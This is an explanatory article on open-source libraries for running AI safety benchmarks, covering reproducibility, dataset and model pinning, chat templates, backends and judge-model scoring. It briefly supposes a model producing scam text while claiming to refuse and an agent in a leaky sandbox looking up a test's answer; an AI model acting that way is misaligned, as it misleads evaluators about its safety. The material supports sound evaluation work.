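# Open-source software for running AI safety benchmarks: reproducibility and adoption

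## What is an evaluation library, and how does it differ from a benchmark?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, intended to measure unsafe behaviour or dangerous capability in an AI model. Each item is one test case, usually a prompt with its expected answer or a criterion for marking the reply. Some safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model refuses. Others set the model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and the score is how often it succeeds.

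An evaluation library, which researchers also call a harness, is software for running many benchmarks on many models. To produce a score, it loads a benchmark's items, sends them to a model, marks the replies and records the outcome. The code that turns an answer into a score is called the scorer. When no fixed rule can mark an answer, the scorer passes it to a second language model, called the judge model.

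*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 evaluation libraries as software. It describes the benchmark as the "what" of an evaluation (tasks, data, reference answers, metrics) and the library, or harness, as the "how" (calling the model, handling errors, adding up results). The study excluded repositories that hold only a dataset, packages that only compute a metric, and large machine-learning frameworks in which evaluation is one step of training. In practice the distinction is less clear, because many benchmarks come with a script that runs them and some libraries include a chosen set of tests.

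The distinction matters because a benchmark can be sound while the library running it is faulty, or the reverse. BBQ, for example, is a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes when a passage does not give it enough information to answer. The correct answer to many of its items is some form of "unknown". Zhao and colleagues cite a fault in one widely used library, the LM Evaluation Harness, whose BBQ code used fixed numbers for the positions of the "unknown" answers. When the task ran on a dataset with a different spread of answers, the code misclassified more than 8,000 of them without giving an error message.

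The reverse case is a weak benchmark run by good software. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point to two earlier studies of models with safety training. The models looked less biased on the usual bias benchmarks, yet amplified biases in realistic, high-risk uses such as medicine. Even if a library loaded and scored every item of such a benchmark correctly, and gave everyone who ran it the same result, that result would still mislead a hospital. Zhao and colleagues call the two problems orthogonal. This is slightly too strong, as they partly concede, because software that checks labels or looks for test items in a model's training data can expose a bad benchmark, though it cannot repair one.

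### One item through the five stages of a run

Zhao and colleagues read the documentation of all 57 libraries, ran parts of the software where the documentation was unclear, and sorted the actions a user has to take into five stages: provisioning (set-up), specification, execution, assessment and reporting. To illustrate these stages, suppose a benchmark contains 200 harmful requests that a model should refuse, including one for a text message that pretends to be from the recipient's bank and tricks them into replying with their password.

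The team running the test first installs the library and gives it the keys it needs to reach the model and the data. The library supplies an installable package and connections to the companies that host models. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, for example, has built-in support for more than 20 model providers. The benchmark author supplies the location of the data, a list of any other software the benchmark needs and, if the requests are sensitive, the conditions of access. Users can install all 57 libraries from source code, but only 12 come as a container image, a packaged copy of the software with everything it depends on. Most teams therefore assemble the environment themselves, and they can end up with package versions that differ from the benchmark author's without noticing.

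Next the team specifies which model to run, which items to use, and what counts as a good answer. This step uses most of the benchmark author's work: the request about the bank, the label marking refusal as the right outcome, the instructions that precede the request, and the rule for marking the reply. The library converts the author's file into its own format, provides a uniform way of naming models, and sets defaults for whatever the author left open, such as the maximum length of a reply. Nobody chose those defaults with this benchmark in mind, so they deserve attention. Support for judge models is also less common than safety work requires. According to Zhao and colleagues, 91.2% of the libraries can prepare reference answers, but only 61.4% can prepare a judge. With the rest, the team has to set up the judge separately, and the record of the run may omit its settings.

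During execution, the library sends the request to the model, collects the reply, and does the same for the other 199 items, handling timeouts and rate limits. For a plain request, the author doesn't need to add anything more. If the item instead told the model to send the fraudulent message itself from a simulated phone, the model would need a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop that let it act as an agent. The scaffold can be a stock part of the library or the author's own code. Nearly all the libraries (94.7%) can run items in batches, whereas 31.6% can run the step-by-step loop that an agent requires.

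Suppose the model says it cannot help anyone impersonate a bank, then writes a convincing example to show what people should watch out for. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the author's rule. The reply passes if the rule is to search for "I cannot help", but fails if a judge model is told to look for usable scam text. The library applies the rule, turns each verdict into a number and combines the 200 numbers into a total. If the model refused 181 requests, or 90.5%, the standard error is √(0.905 × 0.095 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. This measures how much the figure would move if the author had drawn a different 200 requests of the same kind. A second model with 88% would therefore not be clearly worse. Of the libraries, 96.5% compute averages and similar totals, but only 22.8% include any estimate of their uncertainty.

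In the reporting stage, the library writes an evaluation log, which records the run's settings and each item's prompt, answer and score. It may also draw charts or send the result to a public leaderboard. The benchmark's author supplies the convention for the headline figure (share refused, or share complied with) and the original scores for comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that reporting was the least supported stage. No single reporting feature appears in more than 45.6% of the libraries, and a third can display a step-by-step trace of what the model did. With the log, a reader can look up the bank item and see how the scorer treated that awkward reply, which the headline figure of 90.5% doesn't show.

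### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

A result can be confirmed in three ways. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup. For example, a team that counted 181 refusals runs the same files against the same model the next day and counts 181 again. Reproducibility means that another team gets the same result with the original code and data, as when a university group runs the first team's repository and also counts 181. Replication means that another team gets the same result with its own implementation, for instance by writing its own loader and scorer from the published description. Since model outputs are often partly random, a sensible team decides beforehand how close two results must be to count as the same.

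Replication is the hardest of the three, and it has failed on some familiar tests. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison of three independent implementations of it, from the LM Evaluation Harness, Stanford University's HELM, and the original code. The three gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. Each implementation could still have been repeatable, and someone else who downloaded it could have reproduced its scores.

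A shared library makes results much easier to reproduce because the second team runs the same code as the first, but both teams also get the same bugs. The fault in the BBQ code would have recurred on every machine with the same data. Another fault in the same library gave one of Meta's Llama models near-perfect marks on a whole set of summarisation tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that it was discovered only when a user compared the output with published results. Agreement between two teams that use the same library is therefore good evidence that they ran the same thing, but weaker evidence that the score is right.

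### From one-off scripts to shared libraries

Early evaluation relied on ad hoc scripts and manual steps that other people found hard to repeat. Biderman and colleagues compare the life of a benchmark to a game of telephone because details get lost each time researchers rewrite the designers' original code to fit their own models. Rewriting is also slow. Even BBQ, which they describe as a supposedly simple and standard test, can take many researcher-hours to implement well.

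EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the LM Evaluation Harness to spare people this work. Its repository dates from 28 August 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. Biderman and colleagues, who develop it, call it an orchestration library. They take no position on which benchmarks matter, but they give every task a default configuration, which users can change. Where conventions conflict, the developers first follow agreed practice among people who train language models, then a clear official implementation, then agreed practice among people who evaluate models, and finally their own choice among the common versions. Model developers' usual practice can therefore override the benchmark author's code. The reasons are mostly practical. Model developers are harder to persuade, and outsiders who want comparable numbers often have to copy their methods because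 they cannot access the models.

HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is more prescriptive. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) starts with a taxonomy of scenarios and the metrics to apply to them, where a scenario combines a task, a domain and a language. The team chose 16 core scenarios and seven categories of metric from this taxonomy, so that readers could see what the selection left out. HELM is therefore both a library and a benchmark. Its developers called it a "living benchmark" and hoped it would change with the technology.

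The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Inspect includes ready-made agents and can confine a model's actions to an isolated environment, or sandbox, so that code the model writes does no harm outside it. Inspect Evals is a separate collection of benchmarks that contributors have implemented to run on Inspect. It started in May 2024 as a handful of examples, and the institute announced it on 13 November 2024 as a joint project with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented it as a solution to the duplicated work that came from every organisation keeping its own implementations. The collection held dozens of evaluations when it was announced and more than 70 by the time of *Developing and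 Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025).

All four projects still exist, but two changed course in 2026. The LM Evaluation Harness is active, and Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues released version 0.4.12 on 11 May (*EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, 2026). The AI Security Institute continues to develop Inspect with Meridian Labs, founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. In *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the institute reports that more than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect.

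Volunteers maintain HELM as time allows, under a *Maintenance Mode Policy* in force since 1 June 2026. They accept bug fixes and notable new models or scenarios, but they no longer add features or put new evaluations on the leaderboards. They warn that scenarios that depend on outside services may break, and they direct users who need active support to other libraries. Before rerunning an old HELM result, it is worth checking that its scenarios and models still work.

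Inspect Evals stopped taking new evaluation code into its own package on 8 May 2026. According to its *About the Register*, contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and list it in a central register. The more than 120 existing evaluations remain available. It is less certain who runs the collection today. Jay, its head of technology and standards, wrote in an undated forum comment that Arcadia Impact ran it under contract to the institute and that a restructuring was under way. In their 2026 account, the maintainers credit another organisation, Generality Labs, with the template for new evaluations but don't name an operator for the whole collection.

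### The parts of an Inspect evaluation

An evaluation in Inspect is a "task" with three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Running the task produces a log.

The dataset is a list of samples, Inspect's word for items. According to the Inspect documentation, a sample's only required field is the input for the model. Optional fields include a target (a literal answer, or a description for a judge model to use), an identifier, free-form metadata and the sandbox. For the invented item, the input would be the request about the bank, the target might be "refuses, and gives no usable scam message", and the category in the metadata could be fraud.

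The solver produces the answer. In the simplest case, it sends the input to the model once and keeps the reply. A solver can also be a chain of steps, such as adding general instructions and then calling the model, or a full agent. The AI Security Institute's tutorial includes a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text on a sandboxed Linux machine. The agent reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats, with up to three attempts at an answer and a limit of 30 messages. This loop and its limits are part of the scaffold, so cutting the attempts from three to one could lower the score even if the test items stayed the same.

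For the hidden-flag exercise, the scorer only checks whether the submitted answer contains the right string. Other built-in scorers mark multiple-choice replies or use a judge model. In the tutorial's judge-based example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another judge. In the bank example, the model that wrote the scam message would therefore also judge whether it had refused.

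The log records the rest. Inspect's *Eval Logs*, from the 2024 documentation, lists its fields: whether the run finished or failed, the task, the model and the time, the solvers and generation settings, every sample with its input, output, target and score, the overall results, and the amount of text the model processed. Inspect's *Log Files*, from the current documentation, describes more than one file format and recommends reading logs through the library's own functions, which return the same object for every format. With this log, a second team can take the saved reply to the bank request, give it to a different judge and see whether the verdict changes, without querying the original model again.

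## What must a library do to load test data, prompts and models correctly?

A second team can re-mark a saved reply using only the log. To send the request to the model again, it needs the original test item, the text around it, the exact model, the settings for generating a reply, and the software that put these together. Much of this is stored on other people's servers and can change without notice. The usual remedy is to pin, or fix, the exact version of each dataset, software package and model that a run uses. A library can pin most of its inputs, but for models that a company hosts, it can often only record what it requested.

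### The test items

Many benchmark authors keep their data on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. A dataset's owner can correct a label, delete an item or rename a column at any time, and a loader that specifies only the dataset's name downloads whatever version is current. Suppose the author of the invented benchmark of 200 harmful requests deletes ten that turned out to be harmless. Two teams can then report scores on different items under the same name, and neither sees an error. Loading the dataset by its revision hash, a long identifier for one saved state, prevents this because the loader either gets those exact files or fails.

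The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.dataset*, the reference page for Inspect's loaders, lists the revision as an optional argument. It can be a hash or a branch name such as "main", but a branch name does not fix the version because the branch changes with every edit. Without a revision, Inspect downloads the data once and then reuses its saved copy, so someone who first downloads the data later may get newer items than a colleague who already has a copy. The institute's introductory example, for a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, does not specify a revision.

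Datasets often come in parts, called splits, for training and testing, and a model may score too well on a split that its developer trained on. Split names don't reliably show which split is the test. In one tutorial, for example, the SimpleQA example loads a split called "train", and another example loads "validation". Inspect therefore requires users to specify the split when they load Hugging Face data.

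Item identifiers let two teams compare their results request by request. Inspect can number the items automatically, but if one team then deletes item 12, its later items get new numbers that no longer match the other team's log. Storing identifiers in the data avoids this problem and lets users rerun chosen items by name, which Inspect supports from the command line. Order matters when a team runs only the first 50 items to save money, or when the library shuffles the options of multiple-choice questions. A seed, the number that starts the random shuffle, makes the order repeatable only if the original list hasn't changed.

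Preprocessing turns the raw records into items. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stores each right answer as a number, and Inspect's example converts it to a letter. An off-by-one error in that conversion would mark nearly every right answer wrong. Problems caused by unusual records are harder to foresee. Biderman and colleagues mention that one question in ARC, a science exam, has five options instead of the usual four, and that three problems in HumanEval, a programming test, lack example tests. Someone who looked at only the first few records before writing the conversion code would miss both. The code should therefore be public and come with tests that cover unusual records as well as normal ones.

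Inspect Evals has a master test that finds every Hugging Face dataset its evaluations use and checks that it still exists and is valid. Contributors can add tests that check whether a dataset has the splits and field types the code needs. These tests would detect a renamed column but not a label that had changed from "refuse" to "comply", since both are text. To detect that, a library needs a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if any character does. Inspect's loaders for CSV and JSON files can read from cloud storage but have no argument for a checksum, so task authors who use them have to write that check themselves.

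### How pile_freelaw disappeared

The LM Evaluation Harness lost a dataset in this way. Its pile_freelaw task uses the legal texts in the Pile, a large collection of text that EleutherAI assembled for training language models. According to Zhao and colleagues, the data became unavailable after its configuration on Hugging Face changed, and the evaluation broke even though nobody had changed the harness's code.

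Tasks built on the Pile are especially likely to break because the collection's Hugging Face page, EleutherAI's *pile*, holds only a readme and a small Python script that fetches the text from elsewhere. In the Hugging Face thread *DatasetGenerationError*, a reply traces a failure to load one part of the Pile, a set of medical abstracts, to an outside address that no longer responded. A revision hash would have preserved the script but not the text at that address.

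A user of pile_freelaw would have noticed the missing data, because a run cannot start without it, but finding the reason could take longer. For the medical abstracts, the software reported only an error while generating the dataset, and according to the reply, this message was misleading. Someone with an old copy of the data on disk might have noticed nothing wrong and kept publishing scores that new users could not reproduce.

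Zhao and colleagues recommend pinning datasets and packages, and adding a canary test, a small check that runs when the library loads and stops immediately if something upstream has changed. A nightly canary test could have alerted the maintainers to the change before their users found it. Neither measure recovers data that is no longer available, so somebody also has to keep a copy with a checksum, if the licence allows it.

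### Prompts and chat templates

Before a test item reaches the model, the library puts it into a prompt, may add a system prompt (general instructions that come before the user's message), and applies a chat template. The template joins the pieces into one string with the special markers that the model learned in training.

Small choices in how a library presents and scores questions can change the results a lot. Biderman and colleagues ran several models on ARC's harder questions in two common formats. In the "cloze" format, the library compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. In the other, the prompt lists lettered options and the library picks the letter with the highest probability. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the first format and 72.4% in the second. GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, about what guessing would give, and on ARC's easier questions it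 fell from 72.4% to 26.5%. When the team read GPT-NeoX-20B's output, they found that it had failed to follow the lettered format, so its low score reflected the format more than a lack of knowledge.

Both formats are legitimate, so no automatic check can flag either as a mistake. The library can only make the choice visible. In the LM Evaluation Harness, the prompt is a line in a configuration file, and a user can report a whole set-up by sharing that file and the library's version. Inspect's documentation shows the system prompt, the judge's instructions and the judge model as parameters of the task, each with a default. Stating the system prompt is useful even when the user leaves it blank, because some chat templates then insert their own. On a benchmark of harmful requests, an inserted line about being safe and respectful could well raise the refusal rate.

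A library must also pin the chat template. An open model's template usually comes with the model's files, so pinning their revision pins the template too. *Evaluation Methodology*, from the language model developer Liquid AI, warns that some templates accept a switch for turning a model's reasoning mode on or off but do not apply it. The company therefore treats its record of the switch as evidence of what it sent, not of how the model behaved. A simple safeguard is to store the fully formatted prompt for one or two items and test whether the library still produces the same string.

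### The model and its settings

A revision hash fixes the weights of a downloadable model, just as it fixes a dataset. A hosted model is harder to pin because the best available identifier is a dated version name, which the company may not offer and can later withdraw. If the team records only a general name, the company can put a newer model behind it, and the refusal rate may then change for reasons unrelated to the benchmark.

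A library must take the provider as an input as well as the model, because several companies may serve the same open model with different software or numerical precision. Inspect puts the provider in the model's name, before a slash. The provider's interface can also determine which tests are possible. Biderman and colleagues point out that many companies' interfaces do not return the probabilities needed for the usual way of scoring multiple-choice questions. Evaluators then have to ask the model to write out its answer, which is a different measurement.

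The main decoding settings, which control how the model writes, are the temperature (how random the choice of words is), the maximum length, and any strings at which the reply should stop. If the maximum length is too short, a reply to the bank request might end after the opening refusal and before the scam message. The library must also apply the settings it records. EleutherAI's *Pull requests*, the harness's list of proposed code changes, includes a fix from May 2024 for a bug that made one backend ignore the temperature a user had set. The configuration file would then have listed a temperature that the run didn't use.

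### One model, two TriviaQA scores

An inference backend is the program that loads a model's weights and computes its output. The LM Evaluation Harness works with several, including "hf", which is based on Hugging Face's transformers library, and vLLM, which is built for speed. Zhao and colleagues cite an issue report in which Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 with vLLM and 0.070 with hf on TriviaQA, a quiz with short written answers.

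Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to incompatible handling of tokenization and generation, but do not specify which detail caused it. Tokenization splits text into the units that a model processes, and backends can differ over details such as whether to add a marker at the start. Generation includes determining when to stop. If a backend lets the model continue past a correct answer and generate another question, a scorer that requires an exact match will reject the whole reply. Another of EleutherAI's proposed changes from May 2024 forces the start marker for Google's Gemma models under vLLM, so mismatches of this sort were not confined to one model.

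Biderman and colleagues explain that each of the harness's backends takes in plain text and returns text or probabilities, with tokenization hidden inside, so that the model and its tokenizer count as a single system. This lets one task run on any model, but it also makes differences between backends easy to overlook. The backend is part of what the benchmark measures, so a report that names only "Llama-2-7B" is incomplete because it omits the backend.

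Some disagreement between backends is normal. In the vLLM forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a reply attributes small gaps to rounding, because the two programs do their arithmetic differently, and expects little effect on quality. Rounding does not plausibly explain a fall from 61.5% to 7.0%. Gaps of a few points are harder to interpret. In *cannot reproduce gsm8k score with vllm*, a Hugging Face thread from 2024, a user reports 72.48 on a mathematics test where a public leaderboard had 68.54. The user had switched to vLLM because it took about an hour and a half, while the leaderboard's backend took more than 15 hours. The user had also moved from the leaderboard's version of the harness to the newest code, so either change could explain the difference.

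A user might not have noticed the TriviaQA fault, because both runs finished and produced a score. Llama-2-7B is so well known that 7% might have looked suspicious next to published figures, but a new model has no published figures. The problem is worse on a safety benchmark, where a fault can improve the score. If the backend garbles every reply to the 200 harmful requests, hardly any reply will contain usable harmful content, and a scorer that counts harmful answers will rate the model as very safe. The simplest check is to run ten items on two backends and read the replies. The harness can run a small subset and save every output.

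### Packages and containers

The software needs pinning as much as the data does. Inspect's changelog lists a fix that stopped long replies from Google's Gemini models being cut off at an output cap, so the same task on the same model could yield a longer answer after an upgrade. Zhao and colleagues mention a library for testing code-writing models that failed to install because its parts required different versions of transformers. A lockfile deals with both problems by listing the exact version of every package, including those that other packages bring in. Without such a record, outsiders have to ask for the details, as in *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, where a user who could not match a leaderboard with the latest harness asks for the exact commit (the saved state of the code) and the command-line options behind the published number.

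A container image, which only 12 of Zhao and colleagues' 57 libraries offer, also fixes the operating system and its tools. It saves other people from installing the software themselves and removes most differences between computers. However, it does not fix a dataset that the library downloads at the start of each run, a model on a company's server, the command-line settings, or the graphics processor, which can affect rounding. It also preserves mistakes, such as the faulty TriviaQA set-up. Images need to be pinned by their digest, a checksum of the image, because a name like "latest" can later refer to a different version, just as "main" can. A Dockerfile contains only the instructions for building an image, and building from it a year later can produce different contents.

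Agent tasks also need a container to sandbox the model's actions. In Inspect's capture-the-flag example, the task author describes a Docker container in a file alongside the task, and the library copies each challenge's files into it. If the sandbox lacks a tool that the challenge requires, the model fails and appears less dangerous than it is. If the sandbox has unintended internet access, the model may look up the answer. Running a known solution in the sandbox before the first real run would reveal a missing tool, but checking for internet access requires a separate test.

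### A configuration that a stranger could rerun

The configuration below is for the invented benchmark and includes a simulated phone for the items in which the model acts. The names and shortened hashes are made up. No library reads this file as it stands, but it contains the information a second team would otherwise have to ask for.

```yaml
dataset:
  location: example-lab/harmful-requests
  revision: 7c1e4b9...         # full commit hash, not "main"
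  split: test
  sha256: 52ab0f3...           # checksum of the data file
  items: hr-001 to hr-200      # identifiers stored in the data
  shuffle: false
code:
  commit: e08d11a...           # includes preprocessing and scorer
  python: "3.12"
  lockfile: uv.lock
prompt:
  system: none
  item_template: prompts/request.txt
  chat_template: from the model files, same revision
model:
  name: example-org/example-model
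  revision: b41f6d2...
  backend: vllm                # version in the lockfile
  temperature: 0
  max_tokens: 1024
judge:
  model: example-host/judge-2026-08-01
  instructions: prompts/judge.txt
  temperature: 0
sandbox:
  image: example-lab/phone@sha256:9d20c7e...
  message_limit: 30
```

The judge's dated name is the least reliable version pin in the file because the judge is a hosted model. Inspect and Inspect Evals split the same fields among the task's code, the command that starts the run, and the log.

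| Input | Inspect | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Required split and optional revision for Hugging Face data | Automatic test that each Hugging Face dataset still exists |
| Items and order | Identifiers from the data or automatic numbering; optional seeds | Set in each task's code |
| Prompts | A step in the solver, or a task parameter | Default in the task, which users can override |
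| Model and judge | Provider and name, given when the run starts | Same as Inspect |
| Software | Ordinary Python package | Installation from a release or an exact commit; versions of both packages in the log |
| Sandbox | Docker and other systems, with limits on messages, tokens, time and cost | Set in each task's code |

Inspect Evals' *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* recommends making a setting a task parameter if it belongs to the evaluation itself, and leaving general runtime controls to Inspect. To reproduce a run, someone else therefore needs the original command or log as well as the task.

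Inspect Evals also gives every task a version made of a number and a letter. Its *Task Versioning* explains that the number counts changes that may make scores incomparable, and the letter marks changes in how users call the task. The example log in its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows the task's version beside those of Inspect and Inspect Evals. A lockfile is still needed to record the versions of other packages.

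Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to run an older version of a benchmark, using the example of MLE-Bench, which tests models on machine-learning competitions. Version 3-A, of 19 February 2026, skips a competition on recognising whale calls because its data had become unavailable. Version 4-B followed a week later and raised the time limit to six minutes. To return to 3-A, a user finds the change that introduced 4-B and installs the commit before it. GPT-4o beat the median competitor in 45.5% of competitions under 3-A and 59.1% under 4-B, and the guide attributes the lower score to the shorter time limit. That is plausible, but each score has a standard error of about 10.5 points. If the two runs are independent, the 13.6-point difference has a standard error of about 15, so chance could account for all of it.

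Old code is of little use if the data it loads is gone. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* describes how to download the data on one machine and copy it to an offline machine running the same release. A team could also keep the downloaded folder as an archive. For newer benchmarks, the checks depend more on each author. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* describes automatic tests for the central collection, but the template for evaluations in the register runs the test suite automatically only if the author adds that step. A change in an upstream dataset could therefore go unnoticed until someone tries to run the benchmark.

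## How are safety answers scored, and how do scoring errors go unnoticed?

When a run ends, the scorer turns the replies to the benchmark items into numbers. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety library with three kinds of scorer: string matching, classifiers trained for the purpose, and judge models. String matching is a fixed rule, as is checking a multiple-choice letter.

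### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and judge models

A fixed rule is ordinary code, so the same reply always gets the same mark, but it only works on answers in the form its author expected. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran the BBQ bias test on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and allowed it one token of output to give the letter of its answer. The model often produced a word such as "Okay" instead, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. BBQ treats high accuracy as a sign of low bias, so anyone who saw only the score would mistake a formatting failure for extreme bias.

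A trained classifier is a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. The weights are usually downloadable, so a team can keep using the same version for years. Many classifiers return a probability, so the team also has to fix the threshold above which an answer counts as unsafe. Even with fixed versions, two classifiers can score the same answers differently. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared HarmBench's classifier with one from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, using ten kinds of attack on 25 models. The gap between the classifiers varied with the model and the attack, so switching classifiers can change the ranking as well as the scores.

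Because a judge model is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, it can apply almost any criterion, but it needs the most pinning.

| Scorer | What to pin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Code, lists of accepted phrases, how the code extracts the answer |
| Trained classifier | Weights, template joining request and reply, maximum input length, threshold |
| Judge model | Dated model name, exact instructions, decoding settings, verdict format, treatment of missing verdicts |

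The exact instructions given to a judge model can change safety scores substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, use each set to mark six models' replies to the HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 sets. Even among versions that differed only in wording, one model's rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. Versions that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", or something similar, tended to produce stricter ratings than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

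Much of this shift came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate changed by 39.6 points. It changed by 5.4 points for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, and by 4.3 for chemical and biological harm. The 24-point range is therefore a poor guide to how much scores would shift on a weapons benchmark. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the instructions produce different scores but not which version is right.

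Missing verdicts are easier to overlook. In Zhang's experiment, the code could not read 4.6% of the judge's outputs. Zhang excluded them and checked that other ways of handling them led to the same main conclusions. Li and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring the judge to fill in named fields. They also store verdicts so that a repeated run returns the same ones, but a team without the stored verdicts would have to query the judge again. A judge may also decline to score some replies. If those are the most harmful ones, excluding them makes the tested model look safer.

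### Why a new judge changes the score

Let *p* be the true share of unsafe answers. The judge's hit rate, *h*, is the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The rate that a benchmark reports is then, on average:

observed rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the judge flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the safe ones. The observed unsafe rate is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.5%. If a new judge flags the same share of unsafe answers but 10% of the safe ones, the observed rate rises to 18%, though the model has not changed. False alarms have a large effect here because safe answers outnumber unsafe ones nine to one.

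*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied AI agents that store memories of earlier work. A human annotator checked 855 cases and found 81 in which the memories had led to a safety failure. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, flagged all 81 and another 80 that the annotator considered fine, which raised the observed failure rate to 18.8% from a true rate of 9.5%. The judge and the annotator still agreed on 90.6% of cases, so a high agreement figure can accompany a failure rate about twice the true one.

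A judge can also make a model look safer than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. In the notation used here, the observed rate is too high when *p* is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *h*) and too low above it. For the first invented judge, this threshold is one third.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 of the judge's verdicts. The judge had missed 26 harmful answers and wrongly flagged about ten harmless ones, so the paper calls its attack success rates lower bounds. The published precision implies that about 195 of the 270 answers were harmful, which means the judge missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. It understated harm overall because most of the answers were harmful. With the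 same error rates, it would overstate harm for a model that usually refuses.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be reversed:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

After this correction, both hypothetical judges give 10%. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers reduce the uncertainty to less than ten percentage points. The correction still works if the benchmark has a different mix of safe and unsafe answers from the labelled sample. It fails if the judge makes more mistakes on the new answers than on the labelled ones, for instance because the new answers come from a model with an unfamiliar style.

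### Comparisons hold up better than levels

Suppose a second model gives unsafe answers 20% of the time. The two models would score 13.5% and 22% with the first judge, and 18% and 26% with the second. Switching judges raises each score by at least four points but only shrinks the gap between the models from 8.5 points to 8. A comparison made with one judge is therefore more reliable than either score, if the judge makes the same proportion of mistakes on both models.

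*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of attacks on guardrails, used a second judge to rescore stored replies without querying the tested models again. The direction of the difference stayed the same in all ten comparisons where scores still had room to change. The paper nonetheless warns against comparing its success rates with those of papers that used another judge. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) treats any change of judge as a new measuring instrument. In its tests of Norwegian safety scenarios, the smallest judge gave a pass or a low severity rating to 44% of the failures that a GPT-5 judge had rated critical or high. Larger local judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 4% of the time when it judged the same failures again.

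Comparisons become less reliable when the judge and a tested model come from the same company. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a model's rate of appropriate answers varied by up to about 20 percentage points depending on which of four judges scored it, and the models' apparent ranking changed once each company's own judge was excluded. Each rate came from 50 answers, so the largest difference is about ten answers.

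Detailed marking criteria can make the choice of judge much less important. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI that acts in physical settings, gives the judge a reference answer and separate criteria for each field of the reply. Replacing GPT-5 as the judge with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash changed no model's score by more than 1.5 points. Writing out what counts as a pass for each item probably does more for reproducibility than only naming a better judge. It also takes more work, and it suits tasks with a known right answer better than open-ended requests.

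### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement is misleading when nearly every answer is safe, because a judge that never flags anything will agree with people most of the time. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *MUSE* (2026), a trained classifier and a judge model agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 replies to direct requests, but kappa was only 0.65. On 140 replies from longer conversations, the classifier agreed with human labels 72.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.

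Some recent studies found good agreement between judges and annotators. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge with fixed settings reached a kappa of 0.86 against one annotator, who marked 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of both without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) used a majority vote of five judges, which reached a kappa of 0.78 for harmfulness against the majority vote of three annotators on 500 replies. The annotators' kappa among themselves was 0.84.

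A judge's kappa with human annotators is less informative when the annotators disagree with each other. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 Bengali replies into safe and unsafe, with a kappa of 0.586. The judge's kappa was 0.666 with one annotator and 0.557 with the other, so on average it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The annotators' kappa fell to 0.286 when they used four labels, partly because they disagreed about where "partial" ended and "harmful" began. Better instructions for the annotators might therefore help more than a better judge.

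In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same replies to about 350 requests. The judges were more consistent on violence and other obvious harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. In those fields, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly did not. The benchmark's author has to settle this policy disagreement in the judges' instructions.

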